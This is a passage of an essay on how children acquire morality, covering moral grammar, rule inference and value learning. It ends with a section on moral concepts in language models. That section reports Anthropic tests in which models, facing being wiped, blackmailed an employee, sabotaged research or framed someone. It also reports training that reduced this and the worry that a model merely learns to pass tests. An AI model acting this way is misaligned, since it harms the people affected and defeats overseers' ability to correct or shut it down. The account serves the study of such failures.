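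Turiel and two colleagues had reported a similar result in 1991. Many American students thought incest was wrong everywhere, whatever the law said, but justified this by appeal to nature, religion or custom rather than harm. These judgements were moral by Turiel's own test, but he and his colleagues preferred to reserve the word "moral" for clearer cases. They could define the word as they liked, but their definition meant that evidence of this kind could no longer count against the claim that morality is about harm, justice and rights.

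### Reasons that come after the verdict

Haidt went on to question whether reasoning produces most moral judgements. His best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling abroad. They use protection, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many people say at once that this is wrong, mention the risk of pregnancy, and then remember the protection. Some run out of reasons but refuse to change their minds, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

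Haidt set out his explanation, the social intuitionist model, in 2001. In this model, a person who hears about Julie and Mark immediately feels that what they did is wrong, and that feeling causes her judgement. She looks for reasons only afterwards, usually because somebody has asked for them. Her reasons can still influence a friend, mainly by giving the friend a new intuition, and occasionally she may reason her way to a different view. Haidt thought that people are born with the beginnings of several kinds of intuition, and that each culture develops some of them and neglects others. On this view, Leah's explanation that hitting hurts is little evidence of how she came to think hitting is wrong.

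Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, challenged the evidence for dumbfounding. They suspected that people did not believe the story's assurance that no harm would follow, which would make it reasonable to keep objecting. They also allowed for reasons other than harm, such as a belief that incest is wrong in itself. Only 14 people in their interviews had no supporting reason. According to the course notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, three of the 14 disapproved of what Julie and Mark did, and only one, about 2 per cent of the sample, was both stubborn and puzzled about it.

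Stanley and colleagues (2019) found another reason people might have for condemning such acts. The more likely participants thought it was that the acts could have caused harm, the more harshly they judged them. Someone who drives home drunk has done wrong even if she arrives safely, and people may think of Julie and Mark in the same way.

Some of Haidt's evidence is harder to explain away. He and Fredrik Bjorklund described an experiment in which people did a second mental task while discussing such stories. The second task made them dumbfounded more often but did not change their judgements. If they had reached those judgements by reasoning on the spot, interfering with their thinking should have changed the judgements too.

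Even so, a judgement that people now make quickly may have developed slowly. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without thinking, although she once had to learn what it means. Similarly, Leah may have puzzled over what happened to Omar and now simply feel that pushing is wrong. Haidt's model could therefore be right about adults' judgements while Turiel is right about how some of their intuitions began. Studies of the reasons adults can give for their judgements about incest are little help in deciding how four-year-olds learn about hitting.

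### Harm that people excuse

Most of Turiel's critics looked for harmless acts that people treat as moral wrongs, but Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, looked for harmful acts that people treat more like breaches of convention. They noticed that researchers had nearly always used playground examples, even when questioning psychopathic murderers.

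Kelly and colleagues surveyed 1,635 adults online and asked each to judge two versions of a story. In one pair, a ship's officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes, either 300 years ago, when whipping was common and almost everyone approved of it, or in 2004. The whip hurts just as much in both versions, so on Turiel's account people should condemn both. Participants were more willing to accept the whipping in the past, and their answers about other harmful acts also didn't follow the expected pattern.

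Participants may instead have thought that whipping was always wrong but that the earlier officer could hardly have known better. Critics have also disputed the study's methods and analysis, which Stich, Fessler and Kelly defended in *On the Morality of Harm*. But in a later study of several societies, published in 2015, Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues found that people judged harmful acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away.

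If these findings hold up, a person who sees that an act hurts someone will not always judge it wrong everywhere. She also has to think that nothing justifies the harm, and societies teach their members that discipline, punishment or war can justify a good deal of pain. Playground examples don't show this, because hardly anyone tells a child there is a good reason to push another child off a swing.

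### Children who disagree with the adults around them

Studies of sharing suggest that culture plays a large part in moral development. In February 2026, Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* described research with more than 400 children aged five to thirteen in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and Shuar communities in Ecuador. The youngest mostly chose what benefited themselves. With age, children's choices about fairness, trust, forgiveness and honesty diverged between communities, in line with what people in each community thought was right. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), on the Congo Basin, notes that earlier studies found differences between societies emerging at about seven to ten years of age.

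Domain theorists cannot dismiss this as a difference in custom, because fairness belongs to their moral domain. They can say that children everywhere understand fairness but disagree about what it requires when need, merit and equality conflict. But the researchers measured what children did, and a child may follow her neighbours' practice without thinking it is right. Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues came closer to measuring belief in *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, where they found that telling American six- to nine-year-olds how common a behaviour was could affect their moral beliefs about it.

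People can absorb a culture without agreeing with it. Wainryb, a constructivist psychologist, objects in *Moral lives across cultures* that people are not copies of one another, and that they criticise, resist and sometimes change the practices they grow up with. Tomasello (2025) reports in *Children's developing understanding of social norms* that even preschoolers invent rules for games and regard them as binding on everyone playing, much as Piaget's older boys did with marbles.

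Some of the clearest cases of disagreement concern meat. Kohlberg's son gave it up at four, and Hussar and Harris (2009), in *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat*, studied six- to ten-year-olds who had given it up in meat-eating families. According to Faunalytics' *Children Who Choose Not To Eat Meat*, the children's reasons were almost entirely about animals' suffering, yet they did not condemn other people for eating meat. This fits awkwardly with Turiel's test, in which a moral wrong is supposed to be wrong for everyone.

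These children had not copied their parents' practice, but they may still have had teachers. Paul Harris said in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Why do young children choose to become vegetarians* that other children influenced them. Like Kohlberg's son, they may also have applied their parents' rules more strictly than their parents did.

More recent research suggests that many children have similar doubts without acting on them. In the University of Exeter's *Children and teenagers more open to meat free diets*, the psychologist Luke McGuire says that children are less likely than adults to find eating meat morally acceptable. A 2025 paper in *Appetite*, which Faunalytics summarises in *More Evidence That Children Think Differently Than Adults About Animals*, found that people who were undecided tended to give reasons on both sides and were less likely than people who approved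 of eating meat to call it natural or necessary.

Culture can also settle such doubts in favour of the usual practice. The University of Exeter's *How cultural traditions like Christmas makes eating meat more acceptable to children* describes an experiment in which Alex Carter and colleagues stressed to children how important a traditional meal was. The children became more accepting of eating meat and more often defended it by appealing to tradition. They could still care about animals while doing this. They had learned what their society counts as a good enough reason to eat one, but the experiment does not show how many of them would still accept that reason after thinking about it for themselves.

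## Inborn knowledge and inference from evidence: accounts that fit neither side

A four-year-old who turns "The boy who is crying is hungry" into a question says "Is the boy who is crying hungry?" The simple rule of moving the first "is" to the front fits most of the questions she has heard, but here it would produce "Is the boy who crying is hungry?", which she doesn't say. Nobody has taught her the right rule, and few parents could state it. Chomsky concluded from such cases that children are born knowing something about how languages work. His argument, known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, is that learners end up knowing so much more than they heard that they must have supplied the difference themselves.

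Some philosophers and psychologists make the same argument about morality, which would put part of it under nature, Meno's third option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language*, a linguistic ability counts as innate only if explaining it requires a learning system dedicated to language. The moral version likewise requires inborn equipment specifically for morality, beyond the general ability to learn that nobody denies children are born with.

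### Rules that nobody teaches

The American philosopher John Rawls suggested the comparison with grammar in 1971. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) developed it into the thesis that all humans have a moral faculty, which judges actions by their causes and consequences. The legal scholar John Mikhail worked out the rules that such a faculty might contain. The argument that Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, outlined goes roughly like this:

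1. People judge new moral cases quickly and in a systematic pattern.
2. To explain the pattern, we have to suppose that they unconsciously apply quite complex rules.
3. Adults rarely teach children these rules, and most could not state them.
4. What children do see and hear would fit many other rules equally well.
5. Children must therefore bring some moral knowledge with them.

Mikhail's main evidence for the first two steps comes from stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, a passenger called Denise can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, Frank can stop it by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Either action would kill one person and save five. Hauser, Mikhail and three colleagues put these stories to thousands of people online and reported in 2007 that 85 per cent would allow Denise to turn the trolley, but only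 12 per cent would allow Frank to push the man.

Mikhail explained the difference with two rules familiar to lawyers. One forbids intentional battery, roughly deliberate physical contact without the other person's consent. The other, the principle of double effect, permits an act with a harmful side effect if the harm is neither the aim nor the means, the good outweighs it, and there is no better way. Frank needs the heavy man's body to stop the trolley, whereas Denise doesn't need anyone to be on the side track.

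Pushing someone is also more violent than turning a trolley, so the researchers added a pair of stories without that difference. Ned and Oscar can each send the trolley round a loop that leads back to the five. On Ned's loop, a heavy man's body will stop it. On Oscar's, a heavy object will stop it, but a man is standing in front of the object. Fifty-six per cent of people would allow Ned to turn the trolley, and 72 per cent would allow Oscar. When asked why they had judged such a pair of cases differently, most people could not give a reason that distinguished them. This supports the third step, since parents can hardly explain a principle they don't know they are using.

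Small children show some of the same pattern. In 2010, Sandra Pellizzoni, Michael Siegal and Luca Surian reported that three- to five-year-olds preferred diverting a danger to pushing someone into its way. Mikhail also cites Nelson's thrown-ball experiment, in which three-year-olds already took account of motives. He claimed only "modest support" for an inborn moral faculty. The idea still has defenders, such as Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*.

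The fourth step is the weakest. Parents may never mention double effect, but they probably often say "he didn't mean to." Children hear adults treat deliberate and accidental harm differently every day, and nobody has shown that this is too little to learn from. The fifth step also has a gap, because children may distinguish means from side effects by understanding plans in general. A boy who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuits knows that he needed the chair but not the scratches on the floor. If that general understanding explains the distinction, the inborn part need not be moral.

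Evidence from other countries is mixed. Edmond Awad and colleagues put three trolley stories to 70,000 people in 42 countries and reported in 2020 that in every country, more people approved of turning the trolley than of pushing the man. That is what we would expect if people had an inborn rule. But approval of pushing varied a good deal between countries, so culture affects at least how much the rule matters.

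### Babies who choose between puppets

The case for inborn knowledge would be much stronger if babies evaluated people before anyone could have taught them to. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that they do. Babies of six and ten months watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. One character then pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. When an experimenter offered the babies both characters, 26 of 28 reached for the helper. They showed no such preference when the characters pushed an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself, which suggested that they cared about the climber's goal.

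Other laboratories then got mixed results with similar shows. A 2018 review by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian put the preference for helpful characters at about two babies in three, well below what the first study had found. The ManyBabies project, in which laboratories run one experiment together, then repeated the hill study using a plan published beforehand, with Hamlin among the researchers. They tested 1,018 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months, in 37 laboratories on five continents, and could use the results of 567. They reported in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024) that 49.3 per cent of the babies who saw the climber chose the helper. Among those who saw a lifeless object, 55.9 per cent chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

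These results remove the best-known evidence that babies evaluate other people's conduct in their first year. Anyone who still cites the 26 babies out of 28 has to explain why a sample twenty times as large showed no such preference. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than people thought, develops later, or does not exist. Showing the hill scene on a screen instead of as a live puppet show may have affected the results. The project also didn't test Hamlin and her colleagues' other scenes, such as one in which a puppet struggles to open a box. But the findings from those scenes come from much smaller studies, like the one that failed to replicate.

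Mikhail's argument is barely weakened, because it relies on the judgments of older children and adults, not babies. His article came out several months before the hill study. An inborn ability could also emerge after the first year, just as puberty comes years after birth. Even if all the babies had chosen the helper, they would have shown only that they liked it. A baby may prefer a useful character to an obstructive one without thinking that anybody did wrong.

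### Working out a rule from who gets told off

Shaun Nichols first explained the difference between morality and custom in terms of people's feelings, and later proposed that children infer many moral rules from evidence. He accepts that nobody tells children exactly what the rules cover, but argues that they still have enough information because they can also learn from what adults don't complain about.

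Seven-year-old Jonas has just started at a school with a greenhouse. He can tell that there is some rule about the plants, and he considers two possibilities. The narrow rule is that children must not damage the plants. It forbids four kinds of act: picking leaves, snapping stems, trampling seedlings and knocking over pots. The wide rule is that children must also not let the plants come to harm. It forbids the same four acts plus four failures to act: leaving a window open on a frosty night, ignoring a dry plant, walking past a fallen pot, and not stopping a classmate who is picking leaves.

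In his first week, the teacher tells off one child for picking leaves, another for snapping a stem and a third for trampling seedlings. Both rules forbid all three acts. But if the wide rule were in force, it would be something of a coincidence that nobody had got into trouble for a failure to act. Suppose Jonas thinks at first that the two rules are equally likely, and that each telling-off is equally likely to be for any of the kinds of conduct a rule forbids. The chance of seeing these three is then:

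- on the narrow rule, 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64
- on the wide rule, 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/512

The evidence is eight times as likely under the narrow rule, so the odds in its favour are now 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89 per cent. Jonas has learned that the rule forbids doing damage but not allowing it, although nobody has mentioned the difference. If the teacher tells off a fourth child for walking past a fallen pot, Jonas can reject the narrow rule.

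This preference for the narrowest rule that fits is called the size principle, and psychologists had already used it to explain how children learn the meanings of words. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, applied it to moral rules. The same reasoning could produce something like Mikhail's double effect. If adults complain only about intended harm, a learner should infer that the rule doesn't cover side effects. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, notes that recorded conversations with children support the assumption about what children hear, since adults mostly talk to them about what the children themselves should or shouldn't do.

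The calculation depends heavily on how Jonas gets his evidence. A teacher can see a child trampling seedlings but may never find out who failed to close a window. Suppose the wide rule is in force, but three-quarters of the tellings-off are for acts because acts are easier to spot. Each kind of act then accounts for 3/16 of the tellings-off, compared with 1/4 under the narrow rule, and the odds after three cases are only about 2.4 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule. A child who overlooked how much easier acts are to spot would be too confident that neglect is allowed.

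People also learn faster than the size principle can explain. In the greenhouse, one telling-off would give odds of only 2 to 1. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example of someone deliberately causing an outcome was enough for people to infer that a rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. This bias could be inborn, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned what rules are usually like. Someone who has opened ten bags of marbles, each all one colour, and then draws a blue marble from an eleventh will expect the rest of that bag to be blue. Similarly, someone who has met hundreds of rules against doing things will expect the next rule to be like them. In support of this, they found that the bias shifted when people had first seen rules of another kind. This shows that experience can change the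 bias, but not that experience created it.

Nichols's *Rational Rules* (2021) extended the approach to several other features of morality, including the common assumption that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed. A child might reasonably infer this from the way adults teach. If they list only what she mustn't do, they presumably don't mind the rest.

Defenders of moral grammar reply that Nichols has assumed most of what needed explaining, because Jonas can compare the two rules only if he already understands damage, intention and what it is to break a rule. This is a strong objection to the view that children start with nothing, but Nichols doesn't claim to explain where those concepts come from. The defenders also object that he has shown how children could learn the rules but not that they learn them this way, and that his rules are far simpler than those for self-defence or negligence.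 May adds that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as not repaying a debt or forgetting a birthday, so the theory has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones.

### Learning how much other people count

Jonas can know the rules and still not know whether to help his cousin or a stranger who needs help more. Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist, thinks children learn how to choose by working out what other people want and believe. In the *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* (2019), he accepts that nothing we see or hear is labelled as moral information, and that the mind has to supply what is missing. But he thinks it does so through this reasoning about other people, which is useful for much more than morality.

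Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, turned this into a mathematical model. A person's moral theory consists of the weights she gives to six things: herself, her family, her group, people who have cooperated with her, members of a wider cooperative community, and everyone. How much another person matters to her is given by

value of a person = sum of the weights that apply to him + any special feeling for him

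Suppose Jonas's aunt gives her family a weight of 0.3, her group 0.2 and everyone 0.1, and ignore the rest. All three weights apply to her sister, for a total of 0.6, but only the last applies to a foreign stranger. On Saturday she can help her sister paint a room, which is worth 10 to her sister, or help the stranger with something worth 30 to him. She compares 0.6 × 10 = 6 with 0.1 × 30 = 3 and helps her sister. She would choose the stranger only if her help were worth more than 60 to him.

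Jonas can't see his aunt's weights, but he can infer them by working out which weights would make her choices likely. After enough Saturdays, he can predict what she would do for a relative he has never met. The model also assumes that people in one group tend to have similar weights, so what he learns about his aunt helps him estimate her neighbours' weights.

He then has to choose his own weights, which he does in two ways in the model. In external alignment, he moves his weights towards those of the people he values. If his aunt is bringing him up, he starts with her. Once he shares her concern for her neighbours, he values them too and starts to move towards their weights. In internal alignment, he changes his weights to fit his feelings about particular people. If he becomes close to a boy from a group to which he gives little or no weight, he can remove the conflict by giving more weight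 to everyone.

Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues simulated both processes in a society of twenty people who at first cared mainly about their families and their own group. When a quarter of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, concern for everyone came to dominate within three generations. It took about ten generations when people mostly became attached to those they already mixed with. Without internal alignment, almost nothing changed, however many attachments people formed.

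The simulations show what would happen if people learned this way, but they don't show that people do. The researchers set the attachments by hand and included caring about everyone among the options from the start, so the learners never had to come up with it. But the model yields the testable prediction that friendship across group boundaries changes people's principles as well as their feelings about one friend.

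### Between telling and rebuilding

Jonas's rule about the greenhouse is hard to classify. Nobody told it to him, and it covers cases he has never seen. But if the teacher follows the narrow rule, Jonas has acquired it from someone who already had it, by watching her apply it. That is transmission by example, although Jonas infers the rule instead of passively receiving it like the wax tablet Kohlberg and Mayer described. His case also weakens the recurring argument for construction that children must have built whatever they were never told.

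If the teacher objects to neglect but rarely catches anyone, Jonas has acquired a rule that nobody at the school holds, so he can't have got it by transmission. He hasn't constructed it either, because he has only chosen between two rules he could already state, which is how Fodor thought all learning worked. Inference of this kind is therefore neither transmission nor construction.

Internal alignment comes closer to construction. It works much like equilibration, and the learner's new weights may match nobody else's. It therefore qualifies as the modest kind of construction that Fodor's argument allows. A follower of Piaget who wants each stage to differ in kind will be disappointed, because the six considerations are the same before and after.

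### Criticising the people one learned from

A learner who takes other people's verdicts as her evidence will have trouble seeing when those verdicts are wrong. Suppose a society punishes theft from its citizens but never theft from foreigners, and a child is unsure whether the rule protects only four kinds of people, all citizens, or eight, including foreigners. After ten punishments, the size principle favors the narrower rule by 1,024 to 1. The more consistently her society ignores thefts from foreigners, the surer she becomes that the rule doesn't protect them, and she is right about what her society's rule is.

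One possible solution is that children don't follow the evidence so strictly. When researchers showed adults and five- to eight-year-olds rules of this sort, both groups extended them to outsiders more readily than the evidence justified. A child with that tendency could learn a broader rule than her parents hold and accuse them of breaking it, much as Kohlberg's son did over meat. This would explain some criticism of a community, but only as the result of mistaking the community's rule for a broader one.

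Agreement causes a similar problem. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people treat wide agreement about a moral claim as evidence that it is true everywhere, not just relative to some standard. May's example of an Australian child suggests that this is a sensible way to learn about the seasons. The child may think that July is winter everywhere until she sees films in which it is summer. But in a society where nearly everyone accepts slavery, the same habit would lead a child to conclude that slavery is acceptable everywhere.

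May objects that Nichols explains how moral ideas spread but not why the people who start them change their minds. He points to the rapid change in American attitudes to gay people, which happened across age groups and religions and so can't be mainly the result of parents teaching children a new rule. He thinks a larger cause was that people learned a daughter or friend was gay and could not go on loving her while condemning everyone like her. This is internal alignment, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate with a homophobic father in the same position. They accept that copying others can only produce mixtures of existing moralities.

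But the conflict between a feeling and a principle doesn't settle which should change. The father could come to love his child less, or decide that his child is an exception. In the model, hating one member of a group can narrow a person's concern just as loving one can widen it. Their other example, Huckleberry Finn, is less helpful. They say that Huck's friendship with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, leads him to revise his values, but in Mark Twain's novel Huck does the right thing by not betraying Jim while still believing that it is wrong and that he will go to hell for it.

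Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2021), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied a kind of reasoning that doesn't take anyone's verdicts as evidence. People sometimes judge an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. In one of the study's stories, someone in a fishing village wants to use a powerful new hook. One such hook would do no harm, but if many people used one, the lake would run out of fish. Adults judged the act by how many others would want to do the same, and children's answers showed a similar pattern. Piaget's ten-year-old reasoned this way when he rejected revenge because there would be no end to it.

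A child who thinks like this can condemn a practice that everyone around her accepts, even if she has never heard anyone object to it. But she still has to decide whose losses matter. A slave owner could ask what would happen if everyone did as he does and conclude that the people he cares about would be well off. The question would trouble him only if he already thought the slaves' losses mattered.

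## How language models acquire moral concepts, and what different kinds of training do

A child can learn why hitting is wrong by seeing how it affects the child who was hit. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns about hitting almost entirely from what people have written. Language models are therefore a good test of how much moral competence transmission can produce without the experience of playing and quarrelling with others. Researchers can also vary a model's training in ways that nobody would try on a child, then check the results on thousands of new cases.

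### Educating a machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that imitated an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". His child machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments. He thought these carried too little information on their own, so the teacher would also give it instructions in a simple language. He expected teachers to have little idea of what was going on inside the machine. Turing was writing about intelligence rather than morality, but his notebook resembles the wax tablet in Kohlberg and Mayer's account of cultural transmission.

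In *Moral Machines* (2009), the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen described two ways to give a machine morality. In the top-down approach, a designer chooses principles, such as Kant's or the utilitarians', and programs the machine to apply them. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from cases, and the designer doesn't state any principles first. Principles conflict and are hard to apply to messy situations, while a designer who relies on cases can't be sure what the machine has learned. Wallach and Allen expected a moral machine to need some of both.

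Language models blur the contrast between programming in moral principles and learning from cases. Their training data includes Kant, his critics and many student essays about him, so his principles are among the cases they learn from, even though nobody programmed them in.

Developers train a model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the correct token more likely. Given "Tom was furious because Anna had broken her", a well-trained model gives a high probability to "promise". A model that predicts millions of such sentences well has learned a lot about what makes people furious, even though nobody labeled the sentences as moral lessons.

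In post-training, developers adjust how the model behaves by giving it example conversations to imitate and rewarding replies that people or other programs rate highly. Some developers add midtraining between pretraining and post-training. In this phase the model continues to predict text, but the developers have chosen or written the text for a purpose.

Pretraining resembles immersion in a culture, and post-training resembles teaching by example and reward. These are methods of transmission, though a learner might still construct something from them that nobody taught it.

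### What appears during pretraining

Turing's teacher could not see inside the machine, but researchers now partly can, using a method called a probe. When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A researcher collects these lists for many sentences, half of which describe something wrong, and fits a simple formula that separates the two halves. If the formula also sorts new sentences correctly, the numbers must contain information about the difference, though this does not show that the model uses that information when it writes an answer.

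*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied probes to OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developers released copies from throughout its early training. One probe was used to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Its average accuracy across the model's layers passed 70 per cent by training step 1,000, after about two billion tokens.

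Another probe was given a harder task, because neither sentence in a pair contained a strongly moral word. In one pair, a man gives his last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. In another, a girl lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Telling these apart requires the model to combine several words. The probe passed 70 per cent at about step 5,000, although this ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on which sentences Reblitz-Richardson held back for testing. By step 5,000, the model had been trained on only about half of one per cent of the text used for the finished model.

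The model distinguished loaded words first and whole situations later, but these don't appear to be stages in Kohlberg's sense, because in his theory a new stage replaces the old one. The probe for loaded words was still about 96 per cent accurate after the harder probe began to work, and nothing in these results suggests that the model first judged actions by single words, ran into trouble and reorganised.

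The order in which the probes succeeded may also depend more on the sentences than on the model. A simple program that checks only which words occur can sort 86 per cent of the first set correctly, but only 63 per cent of the second. Probes for the tone of a description and for correct grammar also succeeded earlier when individual words were better clues to the answer.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore used a different test to show that the model combines words. A probe trained on three kinds of sentence had to sort a fourth kind that shared almost none of the words that signal the answer. It was right 85 per cent of the time in the finished model, compared with 60 per cent for the crude program. This is good evidence that the model represents something about the situation. The result also makes the timing less certain, because accuracy on this test had already passed 70 per cent by step 3,000.

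In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) next asked how different moral ideas relate to each other inside a model. The study used six categories from moral foundations theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory grew out of Haidt's idea that people have several kinds of moral intuition. Each probe picks out a direction in the space of the model's activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

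The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, while six non-moral directions, for features such as tense and topic, averaged 0.013. The model's representations of different wrongs therefore partly overlap. This overlap formed early. The average rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 at step 5,000, then slipped to 0.29 by step 36,000. The moral directions may share emotional charge rather than anything specifically moral, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the comparison that would settle this.

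In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues compared seven models that had only been through pretraining with their post-trained versions. They measured how well each model separated text about five of the moral foundations from text about breaches of convention, a comparison they took from Turiel. After pretraining alone, all seven models separated all five foundations from breaches of convention, though the weakest separations were only slightly better than chance.

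Post-training then strengthened the separation for care in one of Meta's Llama models but weakened it for all five foundations in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Yu and colleagues concluded that post-training rewires a model's existing moral structure rather than creating it. They also found that pushing a model's internal numbers along one of these directions shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way. So the information can affect what the model does, which a probe alone could not show.

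Turiel thought that children learn to distinguish morality from convention by taking part in different kinds of event. A language model has learned at least a rough version of the distinction from text, without taking part in any such events. This shows that what people write contains enough information for a learner to find the distinction, which makes the transmission account more plausible. It does not show that children learn the distinction the same way, because the people who wrote the text had taken part in such events themselves.

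A model that has learned about morality will not necessarily behave well, because predicting text well requires being able to continue both a villain's speech and a saint's. Much of post-training consists of making continuations like the saint's more likely.

### Statements, stories and Darwin

In the same study of OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson further trained the copy from step 1,000 on three texts separately. The first was a collection of fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen. The second was a long series of bare moral statements, such as "Stealing is wrong". The third was by Charles Darwin and had no particular moral content.

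Afterwards a probe for moral words worked equally well in all three versions, with a best accuracy of 74 or 75 per cent. Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the model's numbers until the probe failed. This took an average noise level of 1.37 after training on the bare statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 after the other two texts. These figures correct for the model's numbers being smaller after training on the statements, which had made the difference look about three times as large. The model had practically memorised the statements, so it had probably learned their wording without connecting it to much else.

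Training on Darwin's writing did about as well as training on the fables, so the damage seems to come from repeating one sentence pattern. The study gives no reason to think that moral stories were especially good for the model. The difference between the fables and the statements was barely statistically significant, and nobody tested whether a model with a more fragile representation behaves any worse.

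### Refusals with and without reasons

In a more direct study of behaviour, researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes did seriously unethical things in fictional tests. In a typical test, a model handling a company's email discovers that an employee is about to have the model wiped. It also learns that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two others, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across the three tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

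In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of situations much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained the model on those. The rate of misconduct fell only to 15 per cent.

They then generated new responses to the same kinds of situation, with extra instructions to think about honesty, rules and the limits of the model's judgement. They removed these instructions before training so the model would learn from the responses alone. The model still did nothing wrong in these transcripts, but now it tended to discuss the ethics of what it could have done. Misconduct fell to about 3 per cent after training on them.

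Their most efficient lessons were conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faced a dilemma. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asked the model for advice.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in situations like the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
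| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Utech found something similar with children, who moved further towards judging by motive when an adult explained her verdicts instead of only stating them. The advice is also a little like Hoffman's reason-giving discipline, except that the model has done nothing wrong and nobody is upset with it.

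The reasons had to be good, and it was not enough for the model to see someone discuss a dilemma at length. Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it using a relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the model's misconduct rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

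It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference between 15 and 3 per cent. In many of the original transcripts, the model carried on with its work as if blackmail were not an option, whereas in the later ones it recognised the option and rejected it. The later transcripts therefore also taught the model to notice what was at stake, which is a separate part of moral competence. To find out which mattered, someone would have to train a model on responses that point out the temptation but give no reason for resisting it.

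The comparison between two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, comes closest to measuring competence. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the tests, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the newer methods. We would expect this if Sonnet 4.5 had mostly learned to pass the tests. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the difference in training.

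Kutasov and colleagues also tried midtraining. They had models write documents about Claude's constitution, as well as stories about AI systems that behave admirably, and trained a model to predict this text. The stories described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, and none was designed around the tests. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later training with rewards. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so a model can evidently learn much about Claude's values without always answering as if it held them.

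All this is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the company has an interest in showing that its methods work. Kutasov and colleagues are fairly open about the limits. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in these tests, but they say this doesn't guarantee that it will behave well in other situations. They tested the methods systematically only on small and medium-sized models, don't fully understand why the methods work, and don't expect them to prevent a model from cheating when its training rewards cheating.

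### Two lessons from the same cheese

Anna's father could not tell from her good behavior what she had learned about promises. Developers who train a model on examples have the same problem, because a set of good examples usually fits more than one rule. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed how a developer can influence which rule the model learns.

In one experiment, researchers used example conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because cream cheese is cheap, because it is American, or for no further reason. The researchers first midtrained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's explained them by a fondness for American things. Both copies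 then trained on the same cheese conversations.

Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer affordable art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Neither the documents nor the conversations mentioned these choices. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect, so the cheese conversations also mattered, but what each model learned from them depended on the explanation in the documents it was trained on first.

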